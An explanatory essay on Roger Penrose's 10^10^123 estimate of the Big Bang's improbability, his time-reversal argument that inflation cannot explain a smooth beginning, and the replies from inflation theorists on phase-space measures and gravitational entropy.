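# Penrose's entropy argument against cosmic inflation

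## How Penrose reached the number 10^10^123

The British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues that the universe began in a state so special that the chance of picking one like it at random, from all the states the universe could have been in, is about 1 in 10^10^123. He thinks cosmic inflation, the leading account of the universe's first moments, cannot explain this.

The number 10^10^123 is a one followed by 10^123 zeros. In *Space-time and Cosmology*, a public lecture at Cambridge, Penrose (1995) said that we could not write it out in full even if we put a zero on every elementary particle in the universe.

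Inflation is a proposed period of accelerated, nearly exponential expansion that ended within roughly 10^-32 seconds of the Big Bang. Alexei Starobinsky, Alan Guth and Andrei Linde developed the idea around 1980. A hypothetical field, the inflaton, supplies the energy that drives the expansion. The theory was meant to solve two problems with older Big Bang models. The horizon problem is that the microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe, has the same temperature all over the sky to about one part in 100,000, yet in those models no signal had had time to cross between regions now on opposite sides of the sky, so nothing could have evened out their temperatures. The flatness problem is that space looks flat (Euclidean) on the largest scales, although in those models any early curvature would have become more pronounced as the universe expanded, and so must have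 started extremely close to zero. If inflation occurred, a tiny patch already at a common temperature swelled by an enormous factor (Penrose mentions 10^60 in his lecture). Everything now visible would come from that patch, and the stretching would have flattened any curvature it had.

### Phase space and the second law

People often explain entropy as disorder, but the number comes out of a more exact definition. Take a gas in a box. A complete description gives the position and momentum of every particle, and physicists treat that whole list as a single point in a space with a vast number of dimensions, called phase space. As the gas evolves, the point wanders. Nobody can measure a gas that finely, so one lumps together all the points that look the same on a large scale, and each such lump is a macrostate. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula gives its entropy:

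S = k log V

Here V is the phase-space volume of the macrostate and k is Boltzmann's constant. Entropies below are in units of k, so S is the natural logarithm of V. The borders between macrostates are partly a matter of choice, as Penrose grants, but the volumes differ so much that the choice hardly matters.

The second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of a closed system does not decrease, now looks almost trivial. A point that starts in a small region and wanders will end up in bigger ones, because they fill nearly all the space around it. But the laws of mechanics work equally well in both directions of time, so the same reasoning implies that entropy was also higher in the past. In Penrose's example, a glass of wine at the edge of a table should have assembled itself out of a mess on the carpet. The real explanation is that somebody put the glass there. That person's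 presence has an explanation too, and the chain leads back through lower and lower entropies to the Big Bang. The second law therefore depends on both the argument about volumes and the assumption that the universe started in a macrostate of very low entropy, which philosophers call the past hypothesis. Penrose estimated how low that entropy was.

### The calculation

*Before the Big Bang*, a 2006 conference paper by Penrose, gives the most compact version of the calculation. It compares the volume of the universe's whole phase space with the volume of the region containing the actual Big Bang. Each volume is the exponential of an entropy, so the ratio between them is the exponential of the difference between the largest entropy the universe could have and the entropy it started with.

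Because an infinite universe would make the larger volume infinite, Penrose counts only the matter in the part of the universe that our past light cone crosses, about 10^80 baryons (protons and neutrons).

The way to give that matter as much entropy as possible is to drop all of it into one black hole. Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found in the 1970s that a black hole has an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon. For a hole of mass m that does not rotate, this works out as

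S = 4πkGm²/ħc

with G the gravitational constant, ħ the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. The square on the mass matters most here. One hole of mass 2m has twice the entropy of two separate holes of mass m, so a single big hole beats any collection of small ones. Collapse of any kind is already a huge gain: *Gibbons-Hawking Entropy and BMN Strings* (2025) puts the Sun's entropy at about 10^58, and at 10^77 for a black hole of the same mass.

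A baryon weighs about 1.7 × 10^-27 kilograms, so 10^80 of them weigh 1.7 × 10^53 kilograms. For that mass, the formula gives an entropy of about 7 × 10^122, which Penrose rounds to 10^123, or 10^43 per baryon. He calls the total a lower bound because it leaves out dark matter.

Penrose argues that the early universe's small size did not limit the number of possible states, because the size of the universe is itself one of the variables of phase space. Phase space therefore does not grow as the universe expands. A collapsing universe could end with all of that entropy in a singularity, where density and curvature become infinite. The laws of physics also permit this history in reverse, starting with a Big Bang that has the same high entropy.

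The universe's initial entropy was tiny by comparison. Apart from black holes, most of today's entropy is in the microwave background, and Penrose puts that entropy at 10^88. Later estimates are higher. Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, found 5.4 × 10^89, and Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, 5.2 × 10^89.

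It makes no difference which of these values one subtracts from 10^123. Subtracting 10^88 changes the total by one part in 10^35, and even the first digit of that total is a guess. The black holes that exist today hold much more entropy than the radiation. Egan and Lineweaver estimate 3 × 10^104, while Profumo and colleagues, who used a newer survey of black-hole masses, put it closer to 10^102. Subtracting either figure would still make a negligible difference.

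The base of the logarithm also makes little difference to the estimate. Boltzmann's logarithm is natural, so strictly the ratio is e^10^123, not 10^10^123. Converting to base 10 multiplies the exponent 10^123 by 0.43, giving 10^122.6.

### From 1979 to the Nobel lecture

The argument goes back to Penrose's 1979 essay *Singularities and time-asymmetry*, which introduced his Weyl curvature hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that a certain part of the curvature of space-time was zero or nearly zero at the Big Bang. The number reached general readers through his book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and a Physics Forums user, bobsmith76, has posted the relevant passage. In that passage, Penrose assumes a closed universe that eventually recollapses, and estimates the entropy of the final crunch as if everything had formed one black hole. This gives an entropy of 10^43 per baryon and 10^123 in total.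 For the starting entropy he gives two figures, 10^101 from the black holes in galaxies and 10^88 from the radiation. He adds that the true figure at the Big Bang was smaller still, and shows that the ratio of phase-space volumes is the same whichever is used. A drawing in the book shows the Creator aiming a pin at a tiny spot in phase space. It reappears in the 1995 lecture, where Penrose adds that the number is infinite for the kind of universe he likes best, an open one with hyperbolic geometry.

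*The Road to Reality* (2004) takes up the problem in chapter 27 with nearly the same inputs as before. Egan and Lineweaver list the book's entropy values as 10^88 for photons and 10^101 for black holes. By 2006 the argument no longer included the recollapse. That year's paper uses the black hole to measure phase space and doesn't require it to form.

Penrose's latest estimate, in his 2020 Nobel lecture *Black Holes, Cosmology and Space-Time Singularities*, includes dark matter, which raises the entropy to about 10^124 and the odds against a uniform Big Bang to exp(10^124) to one. This increase is about what the formula predicts. There is roughly five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter, so including it raises the mass about sixfold and the entropy about thirty-six-fold.

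### Would the black hole fit?

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and the simplest explanation is a positive cosmological constant, written Λ, which acts as a fixed energy of empty space. This constant creates a difficulty for Penrose's black hole. In a universe with a positive Λ, every observer has a horizon, and light leaving now from beyond it will never reach them. As matter thins out, the universe approaches de Sitter space, which is empty space expanding under Λ alone. Gary Gibbons and Hawking showed that this horizon also has entropy, given by the same area rule as for black holes.

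The cosmological constant, Λ, also limits the size of a black hole. Hayward, Shiromizu and Nakao (1994), in *A cosmological constant limits the size of black holes*, proved that a hole's area cannot exceed 4π/Λ, a third of the area of the de Sitter horizon. For a hole without charge or spin, this limits the mass to 1/(3√Λ) in units where G and c equal one. The observed value of Λ gives a limit of about 4 × 10^52 kilograms, and Penrose's hole has four times that mass. The radius of Penrose's hole would be some 26 billion light-years, while Profumo and colleagues place the cosmic horizon at 16.7 billion. *Maximum size of black holes in our accelerating Universe* (2022) tightens the limit by allowing for rotation, gravitational waves and matter.

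Since the hole would not fit inside the cosmological horizon, an obvious substitute for its entropy is that of the horizon itself, which is 2.6 × 10^122 according to Egan and Lineweaver and 3.0 × 10^122 in the newer census. With that as the maximum, 10^10^123 becomes roughly 10^10^122. In *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010), Egan reached a similar maximum by applying a bound due to Raphael Bousso to the matter in today's observable universe, where it levels off near 10^123. All this assumes that the cosmological constant is constant. Profumo and colleagues point out that if dark energy decays some day, there may be no such horizon, and so no such cap on the entropy.

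The top exponent in 10^10^123 barely changes, but the ratio itself shrinks by a factor with nearly 10^123 digits. The ratio is still extremely large, which is all Penrose's argument requires.

### A beginning in thermal equilibrium

The microwave background, the best evidence that the Big Bang happened, presents an apparent paradox. Its spectrum follows the Planck curve very closely, which indicates thermal equilibrium. Thermal equilibrium is the state of maximum entropy, and its macrostate is usually larger than all the others combined. The universe therefore seems to have started at maximum entropy, with no room for entropy to increase.

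Penrose answers that the matter was in equilibrium but gravity was not, and he illustrates this in his Nobel lecture with two boxes. In the first, gas released from a small compartment in the corner spreads until it is uniform, and its entropy rises. The second box is the size of a galaxy and has stars scattered evenly through it. Gravity pulls the stars into clumps, and perhaps eventually into a black hole, which also raises the entropy. An even distribution therefore has high entropy for the gas but low entropy for the stars. The early universe was a hot gas spread evenly through space, so its matter had nearly the maximum entropy, while its gravitational degrees of freedom (the ways in which space-time itself can be lumpy or carry waves) were almost entirely unexcited. Penrose says the low entropy was "in gravity and only in the gravity".

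Many cosmologists agree with Penrose up to this point. Profumo and colleagues also divide the early entropy into a thermal part at its maximum and a gravitational part at its minimum, but they attribute the low gravitational part to inflation, which Penrose denies. Nobody has a general formula for gravitational entropy. *Entropy applications in cosmology* (2026), a review, reports that it still has no accepted definition, and Penrose concedes the gap. This affects his number less than it might seem, because the calculation uses the black-hole formula for the high-entropy end and, for the low end, needs only that the gravitational entropy of the smooth early universe was small compared with 10^123.

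The philosopher of physics David Wallace objects for a different reason. In *Gravity, entropy, and cosmology* (2009), he argues that the usual story confuses the entropy of gravity with gravity's effect on the entropy of everything else. He compares gravity to electromagnetism in a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Electromagnetism strongly affects a plasma's behavior because it changes the energy of each arrangement of the particles, but the field's own share of the entropy is often negligible. Wallace says gravity is mostly similar, and outside black holes it can be treated as a plain force between bits of matter.

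Wallace calculates on those terms that clumping lowers the entropy of the matter. He roughly estimates that a baryon in a star today has about 25 units less entropy than it had 300,000 years after the Big Bang. Total entropy still rises, because the contracting gas gives off heat and the radiation carries away more entropy than the gas loses. When a black hole forms, however, the collapsing object itself gains the entropy. Wallace therefore regards black holes as a special case, while most writers regard them as the extreme end of ordinary clumping.

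He also disagrees with Penrose about what keeps the Sun shining. *The Emperor's New Mind* traces the low entropy we live on to the diffuse gas left by the Big Bang. But a typical star contracts for about ten million years and then burns hydrogen for ten billion, so most of the entropy it makes comes from fusion. The source of low entropy is unburnt hydrogen, which is plentiful because the early universe expanded and cooled too fast for fusion to use it up. Only about a quarter of the protons and neutrons ended up in helium. That early fusion raised the entropy while matter was still almost perfectly smooth, so it is a counterexample to the idea that the second law depends on clumping. *Gravity, Entropy, and Cosmology* describes gravity as a catalyst for starlight, like the spark that ignites a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen.

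This is a good objection to the words "only in the gravity", but it does not affect the number. Wallace says outright that he is not addressing the improbability of the initial state, and that gravitational entropy would be "highly relevant" to that question because of black holes. His revised account still gives the uniform beginning as one of two reasons why the early universe was out of equilibrium, along with its expansion. The quantities he corrects are also far too small to matter here, at 25 units of entropy per baryon compared with 10^43 per baryon for Penrose's black hole. The light that stars and active galaxies have since added to the universe holds about 2 × 10^87 units by Profumo and colleagues' count, less than one per cent of the microwave background's entropy.

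## Why Penrose says inflation cannot explain the special beginning

Penrose once asked the cosmologist James Peebles why nobody in the field studied Big Bangs with complicated, irregular singularities. The singularity theorems that he and Hawking had proved work the same way in both directions of time, so they allowed the universe to have begun as irregular as one expects the inside of a black hole to be. Peebles answered, as Penrose recalls in his Nobel lecture, "because the universe is not like that". Penrose agreed, but wanted to know why. Inflation theorists later said that inflation would have smoothed out any irregularities in the Big Bang. Penrose has never believed this, and his main reason does not depend on any particular model of inflation.

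### The time-reversal argument

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. The laws of physics, including the equations of the inflaton, work equally well with time reversed.
2. A collapsing universe with ordinary irregularities in it forms black holes, which merge into one extremely irregular singularity. This happens with or without an inflaton.
3. The same laws therefore allow that history in reverse, as a universe that begins with an extremely irregular Big Bang.
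4. Irregular beginnings fill nearly all of phase space, and smooth ones fill a tiny share of it.
5. So adding an inflaton to the laws does not explain why our Big Bang was smooth.

Reversibility needs one small qualification. The weak nuclear force slightly breaks the symmetry between past and future, but physicists recover it by also swapping matter with antimatter and left with right, and the argument works just as well with that combined reversal. For the inflaton one can check the symmetry directly. In a uniform universe the field obeys

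φ̈ + 3Hφ̇ + V′(φ) = 0

where φ is the value of the field, the dots are rates of change in time, H is the expansion rate and V′ is the slope of the field's potential energy. Reversing time flips the sign of both H and φ̇, so their product stays the same and the equation does not change.

While the universe expands, the middle term acts as friction, so the field easily rolls slowly and can stay high on its potential, where its energy drives inflation. While the universe contracts, H is negative and the same term speeds the field up, which makes slow rolling very hard to sustain.

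Penrose gets to the merging black holes by imagining the universe collapsing instead of expanding. A perfectly uniform universe could contract to a smooth end, but gravity makes any irregularities grow. This leads to the kind of singularity that Belinskii, Khalatnikov, Lifshitz and Misner studied around 1970, in which the curvature diverges in an extremely complicated way. Reversed in time, the collapse becomes a universe full of white holes, which are time-reversed black holes that things can leave but not enter. Penrose adds in his 1995 lecture that such a universe would have no second law of thermodynamics.

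Time reversal also explains more fully why the early universe's small size did not limit its possible states. Under reversible laws, two different states never evolve into the same state, so a collapsing universe must have as many possible states when it is tiny as it had when it was large. Penrose writes in the 2006 paper that a singularity at the end of a collapse should involve as many degrees of freedom as the universe had before, and a singularity at the beginning could involve just as many.

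If Penrose's argument is right, a universe that inflates and comes out smooth must have started in an unusual state. This does not rule out inflation, though Penrose separately thinks there was none after the Big Bang. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because "nearly all" is meaningful only if phase-space volume is the right way to count possible beginnings, and many inflation theorists deny that it is.

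The 1995 lecture also includes a simpler version of the argument that doesn't use time reversal. If the initial state was random, it was a horrendous mess. Expanding it by a factor of 10^60 gives a bigger mess, and Penrose says it looks worse the more it expands. This assumes that the irregularities go down to the smallest scales, so that stretching keeps bringing new ones into view. If space is already smooth below some scale, enough stretching will make everything visible look uniform, but then the initial smooth patch needs an explanation.

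Penrose points out in his Nobel lecture that conventional cosmological models assume a uniform universe, so they do not address why ours avoided the far more probable irregular singularities. He had already treated large-scale uniformity and the second law as problems for inflation in *Difficulties with inflationary cosmology* (1989).

### Inflation and deflation

Others had by then debated whether inflation could explain the arrow of time. The physicist Paul Davies proposed in *Nature* in 1983 that it could, since inflation leaves behind a smooth universe in which gravity can then make entropy grow. Don Page replied in the same journal that year with *Inflation does not explain time asymmetry*. He argued that the laws behind inflation do not favor either direction of time, so Davies could get an arrow only by assuming a special initial condition.

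Stefan Hollands and Robert Wald made the argument more precise in *An Alternative to Inflation* (2002). They think the usual puzzles about smoothness and flatness rest on an image of a "blindfolded Creator" throwing a dart at a board of possible initial conditions. In that picture, the dart landed somewhere very unlikely, so one wants a physical process that would have produced our universe from almost anywhere on the board.

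Hollands and Wald reject this picture for the universe. It suits a box of gas, which becomes uniform even if someone fills it carelessly, because the gas evens out under the second law. But the second law itself comes from the initial state of the universe, so they would rather have a theory of initial conditions that explains the law than use the law to explain those conditions.

They then accept the dartboard for the sake of argument. Consider all the universes that begin in a bang, grow large and recollapse. Deflation is the time reverse of inflation, an exponential contraction just before the final crunch. Let A be the set of initial states that lead to inflation, and μ(A) its size according to whatever measure the Creator's dart follows. Reversing every state in A gives exactly the final states of the universes that deflate, and one assigns this reversed set the same size, μ(A). Let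 D be the set of initial states that evolve into those endings. If evolution preserves size, as Liouville's theorem says it does for phase-space volume, then

μ(D) = μ(A)

and inflation is exactly as probable as deflation.

The proof does not establish how probable inflation or deflation is. But if inflation was likely, deflation must be likely too, and Hollands and Wald find deflation absurdly unlikely. The matter in a collapsing universe would have to turn its energy, all together, into motion of the inflaton field. The field would then have to climb its potential hill and stay balanced near the top while the universe shrank.

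They are more generous to inflation than Penrose is. They suppose that the dart had a chance of 10^-10^10 of hitting a smooth universe directly, and a chance of 10^-10 of hitting one that inflates. Inflation would then have made a universe like ours enormously more likely. They still doubt that this would count as an explanation, and they admit that nobody can calculate the real probabilities without knowing the measure.

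Hollands and Wald also regard inflation as very successful at explaining the small departures from uniformity that later grew into galaxies. Inflation stretches quantum fluctuations into density ripples of nearly equal strength on all scales, which matches observations of the microwave background. They propose a way to produce the same ripples without inflation, but it requires an assumption about each fluctuation's initial state. The time-reversal argument does not weaken this evidence, which is a better reason to believe in inflation than the universe's smoothness.

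### The Weyl curvature hypothesis

Penrose's own proposal is a rule about the curvature of space-time at the Big Bang. In general relativity, the full curvature is the sum of Ricci curvature and Weyl curvature. Penrose explains them with an astronaut surrounded by a sphere of particles, all initially at rest and falling freely. If the Earth is below, it pulls a little harder on the nearer particles and draws the ones at the sides slightly inwards. The sphere stretches into an ellipsoid, at first without changing its volume. This stretching is an effect of Weyl curvature, which also causes the ocean tides. If the sphere instead surrounds the Earth, the particles fall inwards and the volume shrinks. This shrinking is an effect of Ricci curvature, which depends on the matter at each place.

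Weyl curvature can exist in empty space, for example in a gravitational wave or outside a star, so Penrose takes it to represent the gravitational degrees of freedom. It is zero in a perfectly uniform universe and grows without limit in a generic collapse. The Weyl curvature hypothesis is that it was zero, or very small, at the Big Bang, but that future singularities are not restricted in this way.

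The hypothesis makes "smooth" more precise, but Penrose concedes in the Nobel lecture that it gives no physical reason for the difference between past and future. For a long time he expected a time-asymmetric theory of quantum gravity to provide that reason. The hypothesis may also be incomplete as a description. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) points out that Weyl curvature does not constrain the expansion rate. According to Wallace, the expansion also helped keep the early universe out of equilibrium.

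Weyl curvature also may not measure entropy. The simplest proposed measure is the ratio of squared Weyl curvature to squared Ricci curvature, which should increase as matter clumps. Sussman, Nájera and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the gravitational "arrow of time"*, calculated this ratio for a family of slightly lumpy expanding universes. It grows at first as the square of the scale factor (the relative size of the universe). With a positive cosmological constant, which our universe appears to have, it later falls towards zero, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics if the ratio measured entropy.

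They compared the ratio with a more elaborate measure that Timothy Clifton, George Ellis and Reza Tavakol proposed in 2013. That measure keeps growing in the same expanding universes. It assigns an energy and a pressure to the Weyl curvature and derives an entropy from the ordinary thermodynamic relation between heat, work and temperature. It gives the Bekenstein-Hawking value for a static black hole, which counts in its favor. But the relation does not supply the temperature, so Clifton, Ellis and Tavakol had to choose one, and *Temperature of free gravitational field* (2026) describes their choice as ad hoc.

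The recipe also does not always give a single answer. Sarma, Nájera and Sussman (2026), in *Gravitational entropy in Petrov Type I spacetimes*, studied the most general kind of Weyl curvature, whereas earlier work had kept to special kinds with more symmetry. Bonilla and Senovilla had found three ways to carry out the key algebraic step in such cases. Sarma and colleagues calculated the gravitational energy for each, and the answers differ. *What makes the gravito-thermodynamic arrow of time coincide with that of proper time?* (2026) suggests adding up the entropy of matter and gravity at each point instead of relying on ratios of curvature.

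These measures can all give a perfectly uniform universe zero gravitational entropy and still differ on everything that follows. This doesn't affect Penrose's number, which uses the black-hole formula. However, the step from "almost no Weyl curvature" to "a tiny region of phase space" still lacks a derivation and rests for now on the physical picture of clumping.

### Before the Big Bang

Paul Tod, an Oxford mathematician and former student of Penrose, found a neater form of the hypothesis using conformal geometry, which keeps track of angles and the paths of light but ignores scale. Multiplying all distances and times by a factor that becomes infinite at the Big Bang stretches the singularity into an ordinary surface. Tod requires the rescaled geometry to be smooth at that surface and able to continue beyond it, which rules out an irregular Big Bang. Rescaling does not change the Weyl tensor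 (the mathematical object that describes Weyl curvature), so the tensor must stay finite at the surface.

Tod used the space-time on the other side of the Big Bang as a mathematical device, but Penrose's conformal cyclic cosmology treats it as the real, remote future of an earlier universe, or "aeon". Once black holes have evaporated and only massless particles remain, nothing can serve as a clock, and a vast cold universe has the same conformal geometry as a small hot one. Joining the aeons forces each Big Bang to be smooth, and the exponential expansion of the previous aeon replaces inflation. The scheme also needs stray electrons to lose their mass or charge eventually, which standard particle physics does not allow for. An, Meissner and colleagues (2018), in *Apparent evidence for Hawking points in the CMB Sky*, reported warm spots in the microwave background, which they attribute to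 black holes that evaporated in the previous aeon. Penrose, a co-author, still cited the paper's confidence level of 99.98% in his Nobel lecture. But Jow and Scott (2019), in *Re-evaluating evidence for Hawking points in the CMB*, had already shown that this figure holds only for ring sizes chosen after the fact. When they also chose the best ring sizes for each simulated sky, 13% of the simulations gave a stronger signal than the real sky. Penrose and Vahe Gurzadyan had earlier reported concentric rings with unusually even temperature. Bodnia, Isenbaev and colleagues (2022), in *The quest for CMB signatures of Conformal Cyclic Cosmology*, traced these to a few abnormally bright or dark spots that distort the search method. In one satellite's data, removing the spots cut the number of five-ring sets from over 200 to practically none. They also found no significant Hawking points, though they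 say this does not disprove the theory. *Cosmology and Philosophy* (2025) notes that the theory has so far failed to convince most cosmologists.

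## How inflation theorists reply, and the dispute over probabilities

Hollands and Wald argued in 2002 that inflation is no more probable than deflation. Kofman, Linde and Mukhanov replied that year, in *Inflationary Theory and Alternative Cosmology*, that inflation starts easily and that running the universe backwards reveals almost nothing about how it began. Their reply also bears on Penrose's argument, which relies on the same reversibility.

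### One patch is enough

They use the simplest model of "chaotic" inflation, in which the inflaton's potential energy is V(φ) = ½m²φ² and m is about a millionth of the Planck mass. Picture a closed universe as it first becomes possible to describe one in terms of ordinary space and time. It is about 10^-33 centimetres across (the Planck length) and has a density of about 10^94 grams per cubic centimetre (the Planck density). The inflaton has kinetic energy if it is changing in time, gradient energy if it differs from place to place, and potential energy. In Planck units the three must add up to about one:

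½φ̇² + ½(∂φ)² + V(φ) ~ 1

Nothing in the model favors one kind of energy, so all three should be similar in size. If the potential energy is at least as large as the other two together, inflation begins, and within about 10^-43 seconds the expansion makes the other two negligible. Kofman and colleagues say the chance of this might be a half, a tenth or even a hundredth, but they see no reason for it to be exponentially small. If the potential energy is smaller, the universe lasts only about 10^-43 seconds, and they doubt such universes should count at all.

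The patch that inflates can start with a mass of 10^-5 grams and no particles. When inflation ends, the inflaton decays into about 10^10^12 particles, of which we can see some 10^88.

Linde and others also argue that if inflation starts high enough on the potential, it always continues somewhere, which is called eternal inflation. The field rolls downhill but also makes random quantum jumps, and high on the potential the jumps outweigh the roll. Each time space expands by a factor of e, about 2.7 (one "e-fold"), an inflating region grows into about twenty regions of its original size. If the field stays high in even a few of them, there is more inflating space than before. Kofman and colleagues think eternal inflation makes the question of initial conditions "nearly irrelevant", because one successful patch produces infinitely many others.

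However, their estimate compares only three forms of the inflaton's energy, in a patch whose geometry is already regular. It omits gravitational waves and other Weyl curvature, the degrees of freedom that Penrose says were almost unexcited.

The reply also works best if inflation starts near the Planck density. Kofman and colleagues cite a formula that puts the chance of a closed inflating universe appearing out of nothing at about e^-S, with S = 3/(8V), where V is the energy density in Planck units. This is no obstacle when V is near one, but for models that inflate at a V of about 10^-12, they put the chance at e^-10^12. Observations have since ruled out the simple power-law potentials, including ½m²φ². The favored replacements have a long, nearly flat plateau, and *Anti-Ultralocality and Plateau Models of Inflation* (Shterenberg, Garfinkle and colleagues, 2026) gives its height as 10^-12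 in the same units. By the formula that Kofman and colleagues used, a universe is therefore exponentially unlikely to appear on such a plateau.

### Does inflation create new states?

Hollands and Wald's proof assumes that evolution preserves phase-space volume. Kofman and colleagues call this assumption "definitely incorrect" for inflation. The patch they consider starts with an entropy of about one and ends with more than 10^10^12. Its particles come from random quantum events, so the original patch could not have contained information about their positions and speeds. The particles also could not fit back into the original patch. At the Planck density, a Planck-sized volume holds at most one particle, so if the universe recollapsed to that density, its visible part alone would still fill more than 10^88 such volumes.

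Hollands and Wald, in *Comment on Inflation and Alternative Cosmology*, reply that creating particles adds no degrees of freedom. These belong to the quantum field, which has the same modes (patterns of vibration) whether they are excited or in their lowest state. Particle creation is irreversible only in the way that breaking an egg is. A broken egg does not reassemble itself, even though the motion of its molecules preserves phase-space volume. Hollands and Wald agree that our universe would not deflate if it recollapsed, and take this as evidence that its beginning was special.

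Their argument is stronger, provided that quantum mechanics is fundamentally reversible. The randomness appears when one follows a single outcome of each quantum event, while the complete quantum state evolves reversibly. But Hollands and Wald concede in a footnote that the number of modes ordinary field theory can handle does grow, because as space expands, waves that were once too short for existing theories to describe get longer and "emerge from the spacetime foam". They think this growth may help to explain the arrow of time.

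Carroll and Tam (2010), in *Unitary Evolution and Cosmological Fine-Tuning*, trace the whole disagreement to whether the number of possible states of a patch of space grows as the patch expands. Like Penrose, they assume that the number is fixed and only the kind of state changes, even though more modes fit in the patch as it grows. The number of modes increases because the longest wave that fits grows with the patch, while the shortest stays at the Planck length. On their view, field theory on a smooth background cannot describe most of the early states. They admit that only a theory of quantum gravity could settle whether the number of states is fixed. If it grew, Penrose could no longer say that irregular beginnings vastly outnumber smooth ones.

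The two sides also argued about how the ripples that grew into galaxies formed. Kofman and colleagues calculated that Hollands and Wald's model for producing them without inflation would have to operate at 10^95 times the Planck density, where nobody can do calculations. Hollands and Wald agreed that their model was unrealistic but did not accept that this favors inflation, because being able to do calculations with a theory is not evidence that it is true.

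### Infinite sets

Kofman and colleagues also raise an objection that does not depend on particle creation. It concerns a plot of the field φ against its rate of change in a flat, uniform universe. While the universe expands, friction draws nearly every path on the plot towards two lines along which the field rolls slowly and space inflates. While it contracts, the same lines repel the paths. Typical expanding universes could therefore inflate even if typical contracting ones do not deflate.

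Kofman and colleagues calculate the probability of inflation by treating all directions on the circle of Planck density as equally likely. Inflation fails only if φ starts between about −1 and 1, out of a range of roughly a million on either side, so the chance of inflation is about 1 − 10^-6. After inflation the field swings back and forth, and nearly all the paths arrive at almost the same phase of the swing. If one instead treats every phase at that late time as equally likely, only about one in a million traces back to inflation. Both calculations use the same laws and histories, but the answers differ because each spreads the probability evenly at a different moment. Kofman and colleagues consider the early moment the natural one.

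Hollands and Wald call the procedure arbitrary. It ignores the size of the universe, which is possible only if space is exactly flat, and it uses a measure that evolution does not preserve. Evolution does preserve the Liouville measure, but under that measure the inflating and non-inflating histories both have infinite measure, as Hawking and Page had found in 1988, so the fraction that inflate is undefined.

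One can cut both sets off at some finite size and then raise the cutoff, but the result depends on how one does it. Schiffrin and Wald (2012), in *Measure and Probability in Cosmology*, compare this to asking how likely a whole number is to be even. Counting in the usual order gives one half. Listing two odd numbers before each even one still reaches every number eventually, but gives one third.

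Hollands and Wald doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of inflation without knowing what process set the initial state. They compare this to guessing whether cows on a distant planet are green. A physicist might use the green share of the visible spectrum, a chemist might use the share of common compounds that are green, and a biologist would think about camouflage. All three methods are reasonable, but there is no reason to trust any of them.

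This also counts against Penrose. He avoids the infinity by counting only a finite amount of matter, but he too has to treat phase-space volume as a measure of how likely a given beginning of the universe is.

Eternal inflation has a similar problem within a single universe. If it produces infinitely many regions of every kind, the claim that most of them look like ours has no definite meaning without a rule for counting them. Gibbons and Turok doubt that anyone can make such counts precise, and chose to compare separate possible universes.

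### Counting whole histories

Gibbons and Turok, in *The Measure Problem in Cosmology* (2006), looked for a finite version of the Liouville measure, counting each complete history once. The measure is infinite because of nearly flat universes, whose overall size nobody can observe, so they treat all universes flatter than some observational limit as the same. The probability of N e-folds of inflation is then suppressed by a factor of about e^-3N. Successful inflation needs some 60 e-folds, which makes the factor about 10^-78. Deflation is equally rare under this measure, as Hollands and Wald's theorem requires.

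The calculation assumes a perfectly uniform universe, a single slowly rolling field, and no reason to favor one history over another. Gibbons and Turok conclude that a fundamental theory has to supply a reason for inflation, not that inflation never happened.

Schiffrin and Wald's version of the calculation shows more clearly where the factor comes from. The measure grows with the cube of the universe's size, so the size has to be capped. If the cap applies at the end of inflation, a universe that went through N e-folds must have started at least e^N times smaller than the cap, which reduces its share of the measure by a factor of e^3N. A cap at the start of inflation does not reduce its share in this way. *Comments on the Canonical Measure in Cosmology* (2012) describes another treatment, in which the probability depends on the cutoff but is not exponentially small. The figure of 10^-78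 is therefore specific to one way of counting universes.

For perfectly uniform universes, Carroll and Tam find that inflation can be very probable, depending on the potential, and that almost all such universes are flat anyway, so there is no flatness problem to solve. Inflation becomes extremely improbable once they allow small irregularities. They took all the histories that look realistic when matter and radiation had equal densities, tens of thousands of years after the Big Bang, and calculated what fraction had been smooth enough to inflate earlier. The fraction is less than 10^(-6.6 × 10^7), or one in a number with 66 million digits. This figure is far less extreme than Penrose's, but it is a fraction of universes already selected for being fairly smooth at that later time. The calculation also relies on the assumptions that our patch evolves almost independently of its surroundings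 and that its number of states is fixed.

Carroll and Tam still see a use for inflation. Without it, the early universe had to be smooth over distances many orders of magnitude larger than the Planck length, whereas inflation needs only a smooth patch of about that length. They say fewer states meet the inflationary condition, but some unknown process might produce them more easily. *In What Sense Is the Early Universe Fine-Tuned?* (Carroll 2014) treats such measures mainly as a source of clues to a better theory, because we have seen only one universe and have no reliable theory of what universes should be like.

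Sean Gryb thinks all these calculations count the wrong things. In *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* he argues that the overall size of the universe has no observable meaning, although its rate of change does, so two descriptions that differ only in size describe the same state. Gibbons and Turok merge universes for a similar reason, but Gryb rewrites the dynamics without size. In the rewritten theory, histories can converge on attractors even though the laws work equally well in both directions of time. Liouville's theorem forbids such convergence in ordinary mechanics. Because Gryb's theory allows it, a beginning in a small region of phase space need not be improbable. He also argues that the past hypothesis either respects the symmetry between descriptions that differ only in size and explains nothing, or explains something by violating that symmetry. His worked example for the smoothness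 of the early universe is particles under Newtonian gravity, and his example for its expansion is a perfectly uniform expanding universe. Neither includes the irregular singularities of general relativity, where Penrose's problem arises.

### Simulating a lumpy start

Physicists can also simulate a lumpy universe. They choose starting values for the inflaton and the geometry of space that satisfy Einstein's equations at the initial moment, then have a computer solve the full equations from there. Goldwirth and Piran did this around 1990 for spherical universes and found that inflation could start only in a patch several times wider than the length scale set by the density of inflationary energy.

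Later groups simulated three dimensions, usually in a periodic box, where anything that leaves on one side comes back on the other. Brady, Clough and colleagues review the results in *Inflaton Dynamics in Higher-Derivative Scalar-Tensor Theories of Gravity* (2026). Inflation is robust in models whose potential varies over a large range of φ. Some dense regions may collapse into black holes, but the space around them inflates, even if the lumps reach the minimum of the potential. In their own simulations, adding likely corrections to general relativity made little difference.

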